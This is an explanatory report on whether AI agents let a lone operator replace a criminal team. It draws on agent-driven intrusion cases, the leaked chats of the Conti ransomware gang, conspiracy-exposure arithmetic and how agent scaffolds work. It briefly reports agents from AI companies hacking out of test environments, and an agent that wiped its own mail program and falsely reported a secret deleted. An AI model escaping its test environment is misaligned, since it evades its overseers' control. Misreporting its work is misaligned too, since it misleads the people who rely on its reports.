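# How AI agents reduce the number of people needed for large-scale crime and harm

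## The claim that one person with AI agents can replace a criminal team

Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn*, published by the security company NorForge in October 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used an open-source program called Cairn to start more than 1,100 attacks by AI agents (language models that act through software tools). Reuters also looked into the attacker and reported break-ins at more than 100 companies, carried out on instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

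Cases like this one have given weight to a general claim about crime and AI. It has three steps:

1. Large frauds, intrusions and propaganda campaigns have needed teams, and the difficulty of recruiting and trusting a team has limited who could attempt them.
2. AI agents can now do much of a team's work.
3. So more people can attempt such harms alone.

Writers on AI-enabled coups apply the same reasoning to the soldiers and officials whom a would-be ruler has to win over. For ordinary crime, the plainest statements come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude against at least 17 organisations, and concludes that a single operator can "achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling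 gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Anthropic can see what its own users do, which few others can. But it chose the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they show that such operations happen without indicating how common they are.

Any of the three steps could be wrong even if the other two are right. The first is a historical claim. Anthropic says cyber operations were once limited by the supply of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and of skilled people to use them. This concerns scarce labour. The claim that trust was also scarce, because an accomplice can steal the proceeds or go to the police, needs separate evidence.

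The second step can be tested experimentally. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of the network without human direction in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The faster one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than its staff had intended. The institute also did not measure how much the models would add to what a human attacker can do, which would test the claim more directly.

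The third step is an inference, and it holds only where agents take over the work that kept people from committing the crime alone. Suppose a fraud requires someone to write to the victims and someone to collect the cash. If a lone fraudster can't collect the cash, an agent that only writes the letters doesn't make the fraud possible.

### Terms

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal it was given. It runs in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and picking the next action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the everyday example of an agent that books a train ticket from Paris to London, where an ordinary chatbot would only name the best train.

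The code around the model, called the *scaffold*, gives it tools, memory, sub-tasks and a schedule. For the train journey, the scaffold would be the program that connects the model to a calendar and a payment form and keeps a list of what it has already booked. Cairn is also a scaffold. Its user enters a starting point and a goal, and the agents post what they discover on a board they can all read. The user can add hints to the same board, as Fagerland explains.

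A *persistent agent* keeps its memory and goals between sessions and runs without a person present. One might store a traveller's preferred times, watch train fares for a month, and buy a ticket at three in the morning when the price drops. Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking espionage group, which it tracks as GTG-10007, used similar agents. They saved target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next, and thirteen of them gathered documents on a schedule while their operators were away.

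The *operator* is the person who sets the agents' goal and starts them. In the train example, this is the traveller. Operators sometimes step in again later. Amazon's investigators studied a Cairn campaign against East Asian universities in which the operator supplied a list of network addresses and a one-line goal, then left the agents alone for most of a day. After the agents had broken into one university, the operator returned for one session to give them a route into a second, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

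An *accomplice* is someone, other than the operator, who knowingly takes part in the harmful act, such as a friend who keeps watch while someone steals a bicycle. An *unwitting helper* does part of the work without knowing its purpose, such as a van driver who delivers the stolen bicycle to its buyer, thinking it is an ordinary sale.

*Misuse* is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a café owner misuses an agent by having it post false reviews of a competitor. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues goals that neither its developer nor its operator wanted. If the owner had asked only for more customers and the agent had posted the false reviews without being told to, that would be misalignment.

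*Refusal* is when a model declines a request it treats as harmful, such as a request to draft a threatening letter to a neighbour. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run it outside the developer's control. A saved copy keeps working whatever the developer later decides, whether someone uses it for translation or for harm.

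### Four kinds of help

Operators have always drawn on people who are not accomplices in the full sense, and agents replace these people to different degrees.

AI agents can do the computer work that accomplices would otherwise do, such as searching for targets, writing code, sorting stolen files and drafting ransom notes. They cannot withdraw money from a cash machine or provide the operator with a real person's name and clean record.

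Agents may well hire unwitting helpers. Krook argues that an agent with a payment card and an account on a gig-work site can get physical jobs done by people who don't know what the jobs are for, and that their criminal liability would probably depend on what they knew. Krook points to RentAHuman, a site where agents post tasks for people. One listing was for someone to meet the agent's user outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The listing is evidence of little more than the technical possibility of such hiring, and Krook describes the site as opaque and its users as coders and grifters. If Krook is right, agents could reduce the number of accomplices in an operation while raising the number of unwitting helpers.

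Knowledge also comes in degrees. In November 2026 Norway's Police Security Service warned that some of the people Russia recruits for sabotage may not realise who is behind it (Defence24, *Norway warns of Russian sabotage as threat to critical infrastructure grows*, 2026). Someone who burns down a warehouse for a stranger's money still knows that it is arson, so they are an accomplice under the definition above, however little they know about who is paying them.

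Coerced workers, such as people whom gangs hold in compounds and force to run scams, know what they are doing but did not choose it. Their operator doesn't need their loyalty but does need buildings and guards, which cost money and attract attention. An AI agent that writes the scam messages would in principle make both the captives and the guards unnecessary, so replacement could go furthest in this group.

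Well before agents existed, people could work without colleagues by buying malware, stolen passwords or ready-made accounts from strangers. Agents can now write some of what an operator used to buy, but the operator also has to buy access to a model. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen access to Claude, and a Russian-speaking criminal who used automation but still paid commercial services to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A seller who knows nothing of the particular crime does not meet the definition of an accomplice, so an operation can depend on a dozen other people and still have no accomplices.

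### Three quantities

Arguments about whether AI "reduces the number of people needed" often slide between three different numbers.

*Accomplices per operation* is the number of people besides the operator who knowingly took part. *People per unit of harm* is the number of people who knowingly took part, including the operator, divided by the harm done. With *a* accomplices and harm *h*, measured in victims or dollars, it is (1 + *a*)/*h*. *The smallest group able to reach a given level of harm* is the fewest people who would have a fair chance of doing that much harm with the tools available at the time.

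AI agents can increase the number of victims a gang cheats without reducing the number of people it needs. In a hypothetical gang, an operator and four accomplices cheat people by letter. Each has time to cheat 20 victims a year, so together they cheat 100. They also need five bank accounts in five real names, because a bank would notice the money if it passed through fewer. If agents take over the letters, the same five people can cheat 1,000 victims a year through the same five accounts. The operator could work alone only if software also removed the need for the other account holders, which may or may not ever be practical.

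| | No agents | Agents write the letters | Agents also replace the account holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims a year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accomplices per operation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| People per 100 victims | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Smallest group able to cheat 100 victims | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest group able to cheat 1,000 victims | 50 | 5 | 1 |

In the middle column, the number of people per unit of harm has fallen tenfold, but the number of accomplices needed is unchanged. Someone who couldn't run this fraud before because they lacked four trusted friends still can't. The smallest group that can do the larger harm has shrunk from fifty to five, while the smallest group for the smaller harm is the same size as before. A claim about "the smallest group" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the amount of harm.

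The three-step form of the claim is about whether the smallest group needed for such crimes has dropped to one. That minimum is the hardest of the three to observe. If a gang of five breaches 100 companies, we learn that five people are enough, but two might have managed. A lone operator who breaches 100 companies does show that one person is enough, at least one with the same skills. A low number of accomplices also means little by itself, since most petty criminals have none.

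Real cases often show that agents let fewer people do a given amount of harm, but not that one person can now do what once required a team. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced attempts on at least 19 organisations within two weeks to what it believes was one operator or a small team using Cairn. The attackers got in, or got data out, at 10 of them, as Help Net Security reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). An attacker's working hours used to limit how many targets they could work on at once, and that limit had plainly risen here. But a single skilled person might already have been able to carry out any one of those break-ins without agents. Established groups can also use agents to attack more targets. The GTG-10007 operators were a team, and agents let them go after roughly fifty organisations.

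### Two neighbouring claims

A different claim is that AI gives unskilled people skills. Anthropic made both this claim and the one about teams in 2025, writing that people with little technical ability had used AI to develop ransomware, work that would once have taken years of training. Its 2026 heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", makes the two claims easier to confuse. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, was more careful in an interview with The Verge that OODA Loop excerpted. He said that an attacker who is already sophisticated can now do alone what would perhaps have taken a team of such people. AI lets that attacker get more work done but doesn't add to their knowledge. A beginner with working ransomware may still need a partner to launder the ransom.

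Some cases could support either claim. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform. Anthropic presents this as a case of a low-level activist becoming a serious threat. Yet the same person built a custom scanner for finding exposed access keys, which takes more than a beginner's skill. It is therefore hard to tell whether the hacktivist had lacked skill or colleagues.

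The other related claim is that AI systems may act harmfully with no malicious person behind them. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a 2021 classification by Hayward and Maas that separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. One person directing agents to rob companies is an example of crime with AI. Crimes by AI include those of systems autonomous enough to depart from what anyone set them to do, and Reuters mentions recent examples in which agents from major AI companies hacked their way out of test environments. Such incidents are evidence of how capable agents are, so they are relevant to the second step. They are not relevant to the third step, because nobody planned a crime and so nobody needed accomplices.

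### What would count against the claim

The second step would look weaker if close reconstructions of attacks kept showing that people had done the decisive work. This has already happened in one case. Unit 42 followed a Chinese-speaking individual, alias knaithe, who directed an agent by Telegram message. The agent found targets and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from exploitation knaithe carried out by hand. A Unit 42 manager still said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that AI had let the attacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. These accounts can both be true if AI increased the number of targets the attacker tried.

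The claim would also be weaker if criminals who seem to work alone turned out to be teams. This could be true even of the case that opened this account. Fagerland ties 14 control panels to one cluster of activity, but calls whoever runs it an "actor" in one place and a "group" in another.

A third kind of contrary evidence would be if agents spread for several years and lone operators only did more of what they could already do alone. The number of people needed per unit of harm would then have fallen, but the smallest group able to cause the worst harms would not have shrunk. Unit 42's reading of the 19-organisation campaign points towards this outcome, since its researchers thought AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity.

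A rise in crime is weak evidence that one person with AI agents can replace a criminal team. Norway's National Security Authority announced in October 2026 that successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months, but it had recorded no offensive use of AI in the country, according to Європейська правда's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026). AI may have been used without being recorded, but attacks can evidently increase for other reasons. Counts of known lone operators can also mislead. Fagerland could watch his attackers only because they had left their control panels open to the internet, and he assumes that state-backed groups would not make that mistake. If disciplined teams are better at hiding than careless individuals, one-person operations will look more common than they are.

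## What accomplices contribute and how the need for them limits harm

The claim that large crimes needed teams, and that teams were hard to assemble, depends on how criminal groups work. Few groups have left records as full as those of Conti, a ransomware gang that encrypted its victims' files and charged for the key. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the gang's internal chats. For *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read 168,624 of the messages, sent under 463 aliases, and traced payments through the Bitcoin addresses in them.

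### What a team supplies

Conti's members mostly supplied labour, much of it dull. In one message, a manager called mango sent the group's leader, stern, the headcount and salary budget of five teams. The last column divides each team's salary budget by its headcount.

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| New team (one member yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
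| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| All five | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

These 81 people were only part of the organisation. Its coders maintained the malware, the servers behind it and the control panels, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up*. Other staff tested the malware. Gray and colleagues conclude that ransomware operations revolve around the mundane work of keeping infrastructure running.

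Some Conti members had specialist skills. Its reverse engineers took finished software apart to learn how it worked, and the group also advertised for people who could get past particular security products. Specialists weren't necessarily paid more, since the reverse engineers' average pay was below the main team's.

Accomplices also contributed knowledge of the victims. Conti wanted writers who could compose convincing letters to individual recipients, especially in the United States, and it employed four people to gather public information. One of its sub-teams attacked only defence and military companies.

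The judgement that members contributed is harder to see in a payroll. Somebody had to decide which victims to attack and how hard to push in negotiations, and members sometimes checked each other's decisions. When one member, probably an outside partner, defended an attack on a sports treatment centre, a senior developer replied that Conti's policy forbade holding healthcare to ransom. The policy was a weak restraint, because Conti also attacked Ireland's national health service.

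### What a team costs its organiser

Gray and colleagues identified $21.9 million in salary payments by Conti and $77.9 million in ransom income. Conti's affiliates, the partners who used its software to break into victims' networks, took a bigger share than its employees. Where the researchers could trace how a ransom was split, Conti most often kept 20% and the affiliate 80%. The totals are incomplete (the firm Chainalysis counted $180 million in proceeds for 2021 alone), but most of the money from a typical ransom evidently went to accomplices.

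Krebs on Security (2022) describes a human resources department at Conti that was constantly interviewing, and it-sa 365 (2022) attributes the constant hiring to high staff turnover. Members of criminal forums mocked the starting pay of $2,000. Staff complained about monotonous work, and many had to write daily reports. According to Fokker and Tologonov (2022), Conti had physical offices and a working day from 10:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, and it paid its staff twice a month.

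The most important people worked in supervision. When Gray and colleagues ranked the aliases by how much each communicated with others, the top five all belonged to managers.

Conti found many of its staff on ordinary Russian job sites, and its managers often hid what the job was. They sometimes said it was security testing for big clients. Some workers wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer. Those who didn't know what the work was for were unwitting helpers rather than accomplices, so Conti had fewer accomplices than employees.

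Conti complicates the idea that trust was scarce, because an established gang with money could hire workers cheaply and use deception in place of some of the trust. But Conti succeeded in recruiting. Would-be organisers who found nobody, or whose first recruit went to the police, leave no record comparable to Conti's archive of 168,000 messages. Scam compounds and Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran propaganda accounts, also needed a payroll.

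Depending on so many people hurt even Conti. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials and the addresses of some of its servers. After the larger leak of 2022, the US State Department offered people who knew Conti's members $10 million for information that would identify or locate them.

### Katyal's argument about groups

In American law, agreeing with others to commit a crime is usually a crime even if the planned crime never happens. Katyal (2003), in *Conspiracy Theory*, defends this rule by arguing that groups are more dangerous than the same people acting separately.

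One reason he gives is economic. It's hard to rob a bank alone, because it takes several armed people, a planner and a lookout. A standing group also saves its members from having to find and bargain with new partners for every job. Dividing the work can also weaken the conscience, since someone who only drives the getaway car may not feel that they have done anything very wrong.

Katyal's other reason is psychological. People who identify with a group tend to become more loyal to it, more extreme and more resistant to outsiders who try to talk them out of a plan. In a study by Paul Cromwell, 30 burglars reconstructed past burglaries and assessed possible targets, sometimes with their usual accomplices present. The results indicated that burglars in groups committed more burglaries and chose their targets more carefully. The sample was small, and Katyal warns that most of the wider psychological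 research did not involve criminals.

Groups also waste effort. In nineteenth-century German rope-pulling experiments, people in pairs pulled at 93% of their individual strength, and people in groups of eight at 49%. Katyal attributes such results partly to shirking, which is easier when nobody can see who contributed what. Preventing shirking was one of the jobs of Conti's managers.

Katyal weighs these dangers against a benefit to the police. When two people commit a crime together, either can testify against the other in return for a lighter sentence. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, Michael Fortier's testimony was the only direct evidence of how Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had planned and prepared the attack. For most of the eighteenth century, authorities in the London area had practically no way to deal with gangs except to promise one member immunity for testifying against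 the rest.

Members of a group also have to communicate, so investigators can intercept what they write and say. The possibility of betrayal slows the group down, because its leaders have to watch members and limit what each one knows.

When an operator uses AI agents instead of accomplices, investigators have no partner to offer a deal to. They may therefore have no witness to what the operator intended, and nobody to pass on what they have heard about other crimes. The operator's instructions to the agents may survive on a computer or with the company that supplies the model, and they may be excellent evidence, but investigators have to find the right computer or account first. The operator can also tell the agents everything they need without worrying that one will trade the information for a shorter sentence.

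Some of the dangers on Katyal's list also disappear, because a lone operator has no group to be loyal to and no friends to egg them on. Agents let the operator divide the labour without accomplices who encourage one another or turn informer. The net effect probably varies from crime to crime.

Morrison, in *Requiring Proof of Conspiratorial Dangerousness*, objects that Katyal considers only criminal groups, and argues that he and Abraham Goldstein disagree because Goldstein considers groups in general. The distinction also affects whether the need for accomplices limits harm, because a criminal group exists only after enough people have agreed to join. Someone looking for accomplices has to start with the people they know, many of whom would refuse or try to talk them out of it. So Katyal could be right that gangs embolden their members even if the need to form a gang deters many people from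 starting.

### The chance that somebody talks

Let *N* be the number of people who know the plan, including the operator, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them exposes it within a year, whether by confessing, boasting or being careless. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one person exposes the plan is therefore

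1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Over *T* years the exponent becomes *NT*. With *p* at 2%, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 7 | 13% | 51% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |

The 2% is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p* from real cases to test whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He took three scandals that insiders had exposed, estimated how many people were involved and for how long, and assumed that each scandal had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

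| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Even the highest of these is about one-eightieth of 2%. If it applied to criminals, a gang of 50 would face a 1.2% risk of exposure in a year, and an operator who replaced the other 49 with software would be only slightly safer.

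Grimes's estimate of *p* probably doesn't hold for criminals. He chose his numbers to favour the conspirators, counting the agency's entire staff as if all 30,000 had known about the surveillance. In the FBI case, he mentions that 28 examiners worked on the discredited hair analysis, and using 28 instead of 500 in his equation raises *p* to about 0.44%. Government employees also seldom face the choice that Katyal describes, between informing on colleagues and spending longer in prison.

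The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* points out an error in the other direction too. Grimes could study only conspiracies that failed, so if others are still secret, the true *p* is lower. Grimes accepts that this is possible but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it. A critic in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) called his values "completely unsupportable".

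Grimes's formula also differs from the one above. He uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as the expected number of leaks a year, which he calls φ, and gives the chance of exposure after *t* years as 1 − *e*^(−φ*t*). For 50 people at 2%, φ is 0.64 and the chance of exposure in the first year is 47% instead of 64%. For seven people it is 12%, and for one it is still 2%. The formula gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ can never be more than 1, a million conspirators would have at least a 37% chance of getting through a year without a leak, however likely each of them was to talk. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed a separate mistake, conceding that his original equation worked only if the number of conspirators stayed the same.

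The absolute risk is therefore uncertain by a factor of hundreds or more. When *p* is small, though, the chance of exposure is about *N* × *p*, so going from seven people to one cuts it roughly sevenfold, whatever the exact value of *p*.

That calculation, like Grimes's, still assumes that leaks are independent. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes them as independent events in a process without memory. But members of a gang quarrel with each other and hear about the same arrests. Suppose that each member has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plan in nine years out of ten, but that a feud raises it to 15.5% in the tenth. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a group of 50 is exposed in a given year drops from 64% to about 30%, because the leaks bunch together in the bad years. For seven people it drops from 13% to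 10%. A lone operator still has a 2% chance, so working alone remains safer, but by less than if leaks were independent.

The value of *p* can also depend on the group. Katyal cites an experiment in which two players could cooperate or betray each other. Only about 5% cooperated after learning that the other player had betrayed them, but almost half did if they had first read a note about the other player's recent break-up. If sympathy for a stranger has this effect, a gang of brothers may be much safer from betrayal than seven people who met online. Fear can make betrayal more likely, since a member who expects someone else to talk has a reason to talk first.

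Grimes also assumes that one leak ends a conspiracy, but Conti kept working for at least six months after its affiliate's leak in 2021. Conti's worst leak came from an outsider, and Grimes's formula leaves outsiders out. The 2% for a lone operator is only the chance of giving oneself away. It excludes the chance that a victim, a bank or a security company finds the operator first, which may well rise with the number of victims.

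### Skill and accomplices as separate barriers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted. Killing on a very large scale takes both ability and motive, and Amodei thinks one person has rarely had both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't release a plague.

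Amodei gives two exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give loners the ability of a virologist, and biology worries him most. He concedes that many violent people are erratic and may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he thinks relying on that would be reckless.

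Amodei is describing a skill barrier. A person can overcome it without anyone else's agreement, by studying or perhaps by following good enough instructions. An accomplice barrier also stops people who have all the necessary skill, because they have to find others willing to help. Anyone they ask may refuse, demand a share or report them, and even those who refuse learn something about the plan.

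A crime's purpose affects how hard it is to recruit accomplices, even when it doesn't change the technical work. A poison is equally difficult to make whether the poisoner wants money or mass death. Conti could offer recruits wages and pass its work off as security testing. A plan to kill strangers for no gain offers most people nothing, so its organiser has to find people who share the motive. Some organisers do find them. Members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. But recruiting should be hardest for the crimes that the fewest people want to commit. This reasoning doesn't establish how often recruits actually refuse.

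AI could lower either barrier without lowering the other. Amodei's argument is mostly about unskilled loners, though he adds that experts may also become able to do more damage. The claim that AI can replace a team applies most directly to experts. The main protection left against them is their lack of motive, and the cases of Kaczynski and Ivins show that this protection sometimes fails.

### What strangers already sold

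In ransomware, the older market in criminal services largely removed the need for trusted friends. Gray and colleagues describe gangs that leased out their malware and ran the payment sites, brokers who sold access to networks they had broken into, and exchanges through which criminals laundered the proceeds. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of a leaked database from the LockBit gang, mentions a $777 entry-level programme through which the gang looked for new affiliates. So someone with a few hundred dollars and no criminal friends could get ransomware without knowing how to write it.

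The market did less to remove the need for other people's cooperation. A ransomware gang that handles the payment and takes a percentage knows what it is helping with, so it is an accomplice even if the two sides never learn each other's names.

Sellers also kept records. The leaked LockBit database contained negotiation chats, details of victims and users' passwords in plain text, so even an affiliate who had told no friend or relative could appear in it.

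Some sellers of criminal services have refused business because too much attention hurts their trade. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led President Biden to threaten action against ransomware networks. Three criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements, and the ransomware gang REvil, which had not carried out the attack, announced that its affiliates would need approval for future targets. The restrictions did not stop the trade. A new forum for ransomware opened the same month, and advertisements continued on messaging services. Still, sellers who worry about attention would have more reason to refuse a buyer who wanted to cause a catastrophe and had no ransom to share.

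Affiliates also had to choose the victims themselves, spread through each network after getting in, and usually handle the negotiations. Buying better malware shortened some of these jobs, but each new victim still took hours of a capable person's time. To attack many companies at once, an affiliate again had to interview, pay and supervise helpers.

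## How a set of AI agents does the work of a team

An operator doesn't have to interview AI agents or pay them a salary. Harmless and criminal projects both need agents and a scaffold, which is the code around the model. The scaffold can start a new agent whenever there is more work, give it a job and pass its results to the others.

### The parts of a scaffold

Suppose a baker wants to know what 60 competing bakeries charge for a sourdough loaf. If she uses AI agents instead of hiring a research firm, she is the operator rather than a client, and she starts by writing a goal: find the 60 prices, spend no more than $20 and deliver a table by Friday.

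The scaffold passes the goal to a planning agent, which does the work of a project manager. The planning agent divides the goal into jobs, such as one for each bakery, one for checking odd prices and one for making the table. It can be the same model as the other agents, with different instructions.

Worker agents do these jobs, as junior researchers would. Each worker gets its own instructions and the information it needs. Sixty workers can look up sixty bakeries at the same time.

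A language model only produces text, so workers need tools, which correspond to a human team's equipment and passwords. When a worker writes a command to open a web page, the scaffold carries out the command and adds the page to what the model reads next. Workers can run programs, edit files and send emails in the same way.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it starts each session with no record of earlier ones. The scaffold therefore keeps a shared memory, such as a folder of files, where workers enter each price and the page it came from. In an office, a records clerk would do this job.

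A schedule replaces the person who draws up the rota. It might start the workers at six every Monday to look for changed prices.

The scaffold can also pause for the baker's approval, for example before a worker emails a bakery that doesn't publish its prices. She then acts as the manager who signs off. She can also correct mistakes, such as a worker entering the price of half a loaf.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes an agent's requests, stored files, model, tools and human oversight as parts of one continuous loop. In the baker's survey, the planning agent can therefore see what the workers have found and assign new jobs. Other designs have no planner. Cairn's agents, for example, coordinate through the board where they post their discoveries. Either way, software takes over some of the supervision as well as the labour. At Conti, supervision occupied the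 best-connected members.

### What persistence adds

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that spread quickly in early 2026. Its users choose a model, run the agent on their own computer and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps.

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* found OpenClaw and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about equal in most respects. But ChatGPT Agent typically worked within a single session, asked for confirmation before sending an email and blocked bank transfers. OpenClaw kept its memory and goals between sessions and didn't require a person to approve individual actions. Trend Micro also found users of Exploit.in, a criminal forum, discussing OpenClaw add-ons for running networks of hijacked computers.

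*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how OpenClaw makes agents persistent. The scaffold stores long-term notes and a daily log in text files, which the agent can search and edit. The agent can also edit its own operating instructions. By default, the scaffold prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs for particular times.

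For the baker, this is the difference between a temp who needs a new briefing each morning and a permanent employee.

The agents showed much less initiative than this design allows. Shapira and colleagues ran a handful of OpenClaw agents around the clock in February 2026 while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents rarely used the checklist or the scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unless their owners told them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions instead. The instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to get right. At first the agent kept answering the same messages, because nobody had specified when it should stop. Many scheduled jobs also failed until an upgrade on 10 February.

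These were early versions of the software, running on the models of the time. The espionage group GTG-10007 used scheduled agents, which suggests that a skilled team can make such work reliable enough to be useful.

### Errors over a long task

Long tasks are difficult for agents because small risks of error accumulate. Suppose a task has 32 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake makes the task fail. The agent will succeed with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%.

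Suppose the agent notices every error and can retry a failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of finishing all 32 steps rises to 0.9975^32, or 92%.

That calculation relies on assumptions that favor the agent. If the agent notices a share *d* of its errors, and a second attempt succeeds with probability *r* after the first has failed, then each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × *r*.

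| Share of errors noticed (*d*) | Chance that a retry works (*r*) | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no retries | 19% |
| 100% | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 43% |
| 100% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |

The agent loses about two-thirds of the benefit of retrying if it misses half its errors or if its retries work only half the time.

Real agents do miss errors. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email program and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the online mailbox. In another test, an agent asked to watch a file started two programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. A planning agent that received such a report would have no reason to order a second attempt.

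Retries are often not independent either. A model that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its test tasks six times. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each run would fail all six on about 1.6% of tasks. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability and always succeeded on another third.

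A checking agent that runs on the same model may well make the same mistake. Shared memory can also spread errors, since a wrong price in the baker's files misleads every worker that reads it. A human colleague with different training might be more likely to spot these errors.

But an operator doesn't always need high reliability. With a 19% success rate, 100 attempts on interchangeable targets will produce about 19 successes. Repeated attempts help less when the operator has a single target, or when failed attempts put the victim on guard.

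### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people on a collection of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

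1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, but its chance would reach 99% only for tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

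The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can do, and agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. METR also treats a job made up of a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Writing to a thousand potential fraud victims is such a job, so agents with short horizons can already do a lot of it in parallel.

In 2025 the horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, was around 110 minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where Cotra works, had few tasks long enough to test the newest models and considered any value above 16 hours unreliable.

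*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

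The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics doubt that such horizons carry over to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that computers score the original tasks, no other agents are involved and mistakes rarely have consequences. In a crime, victims and defenders respond, and a mistake can raise the alarm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identifies a statistical problem. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model needs much less improvement to raise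 its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

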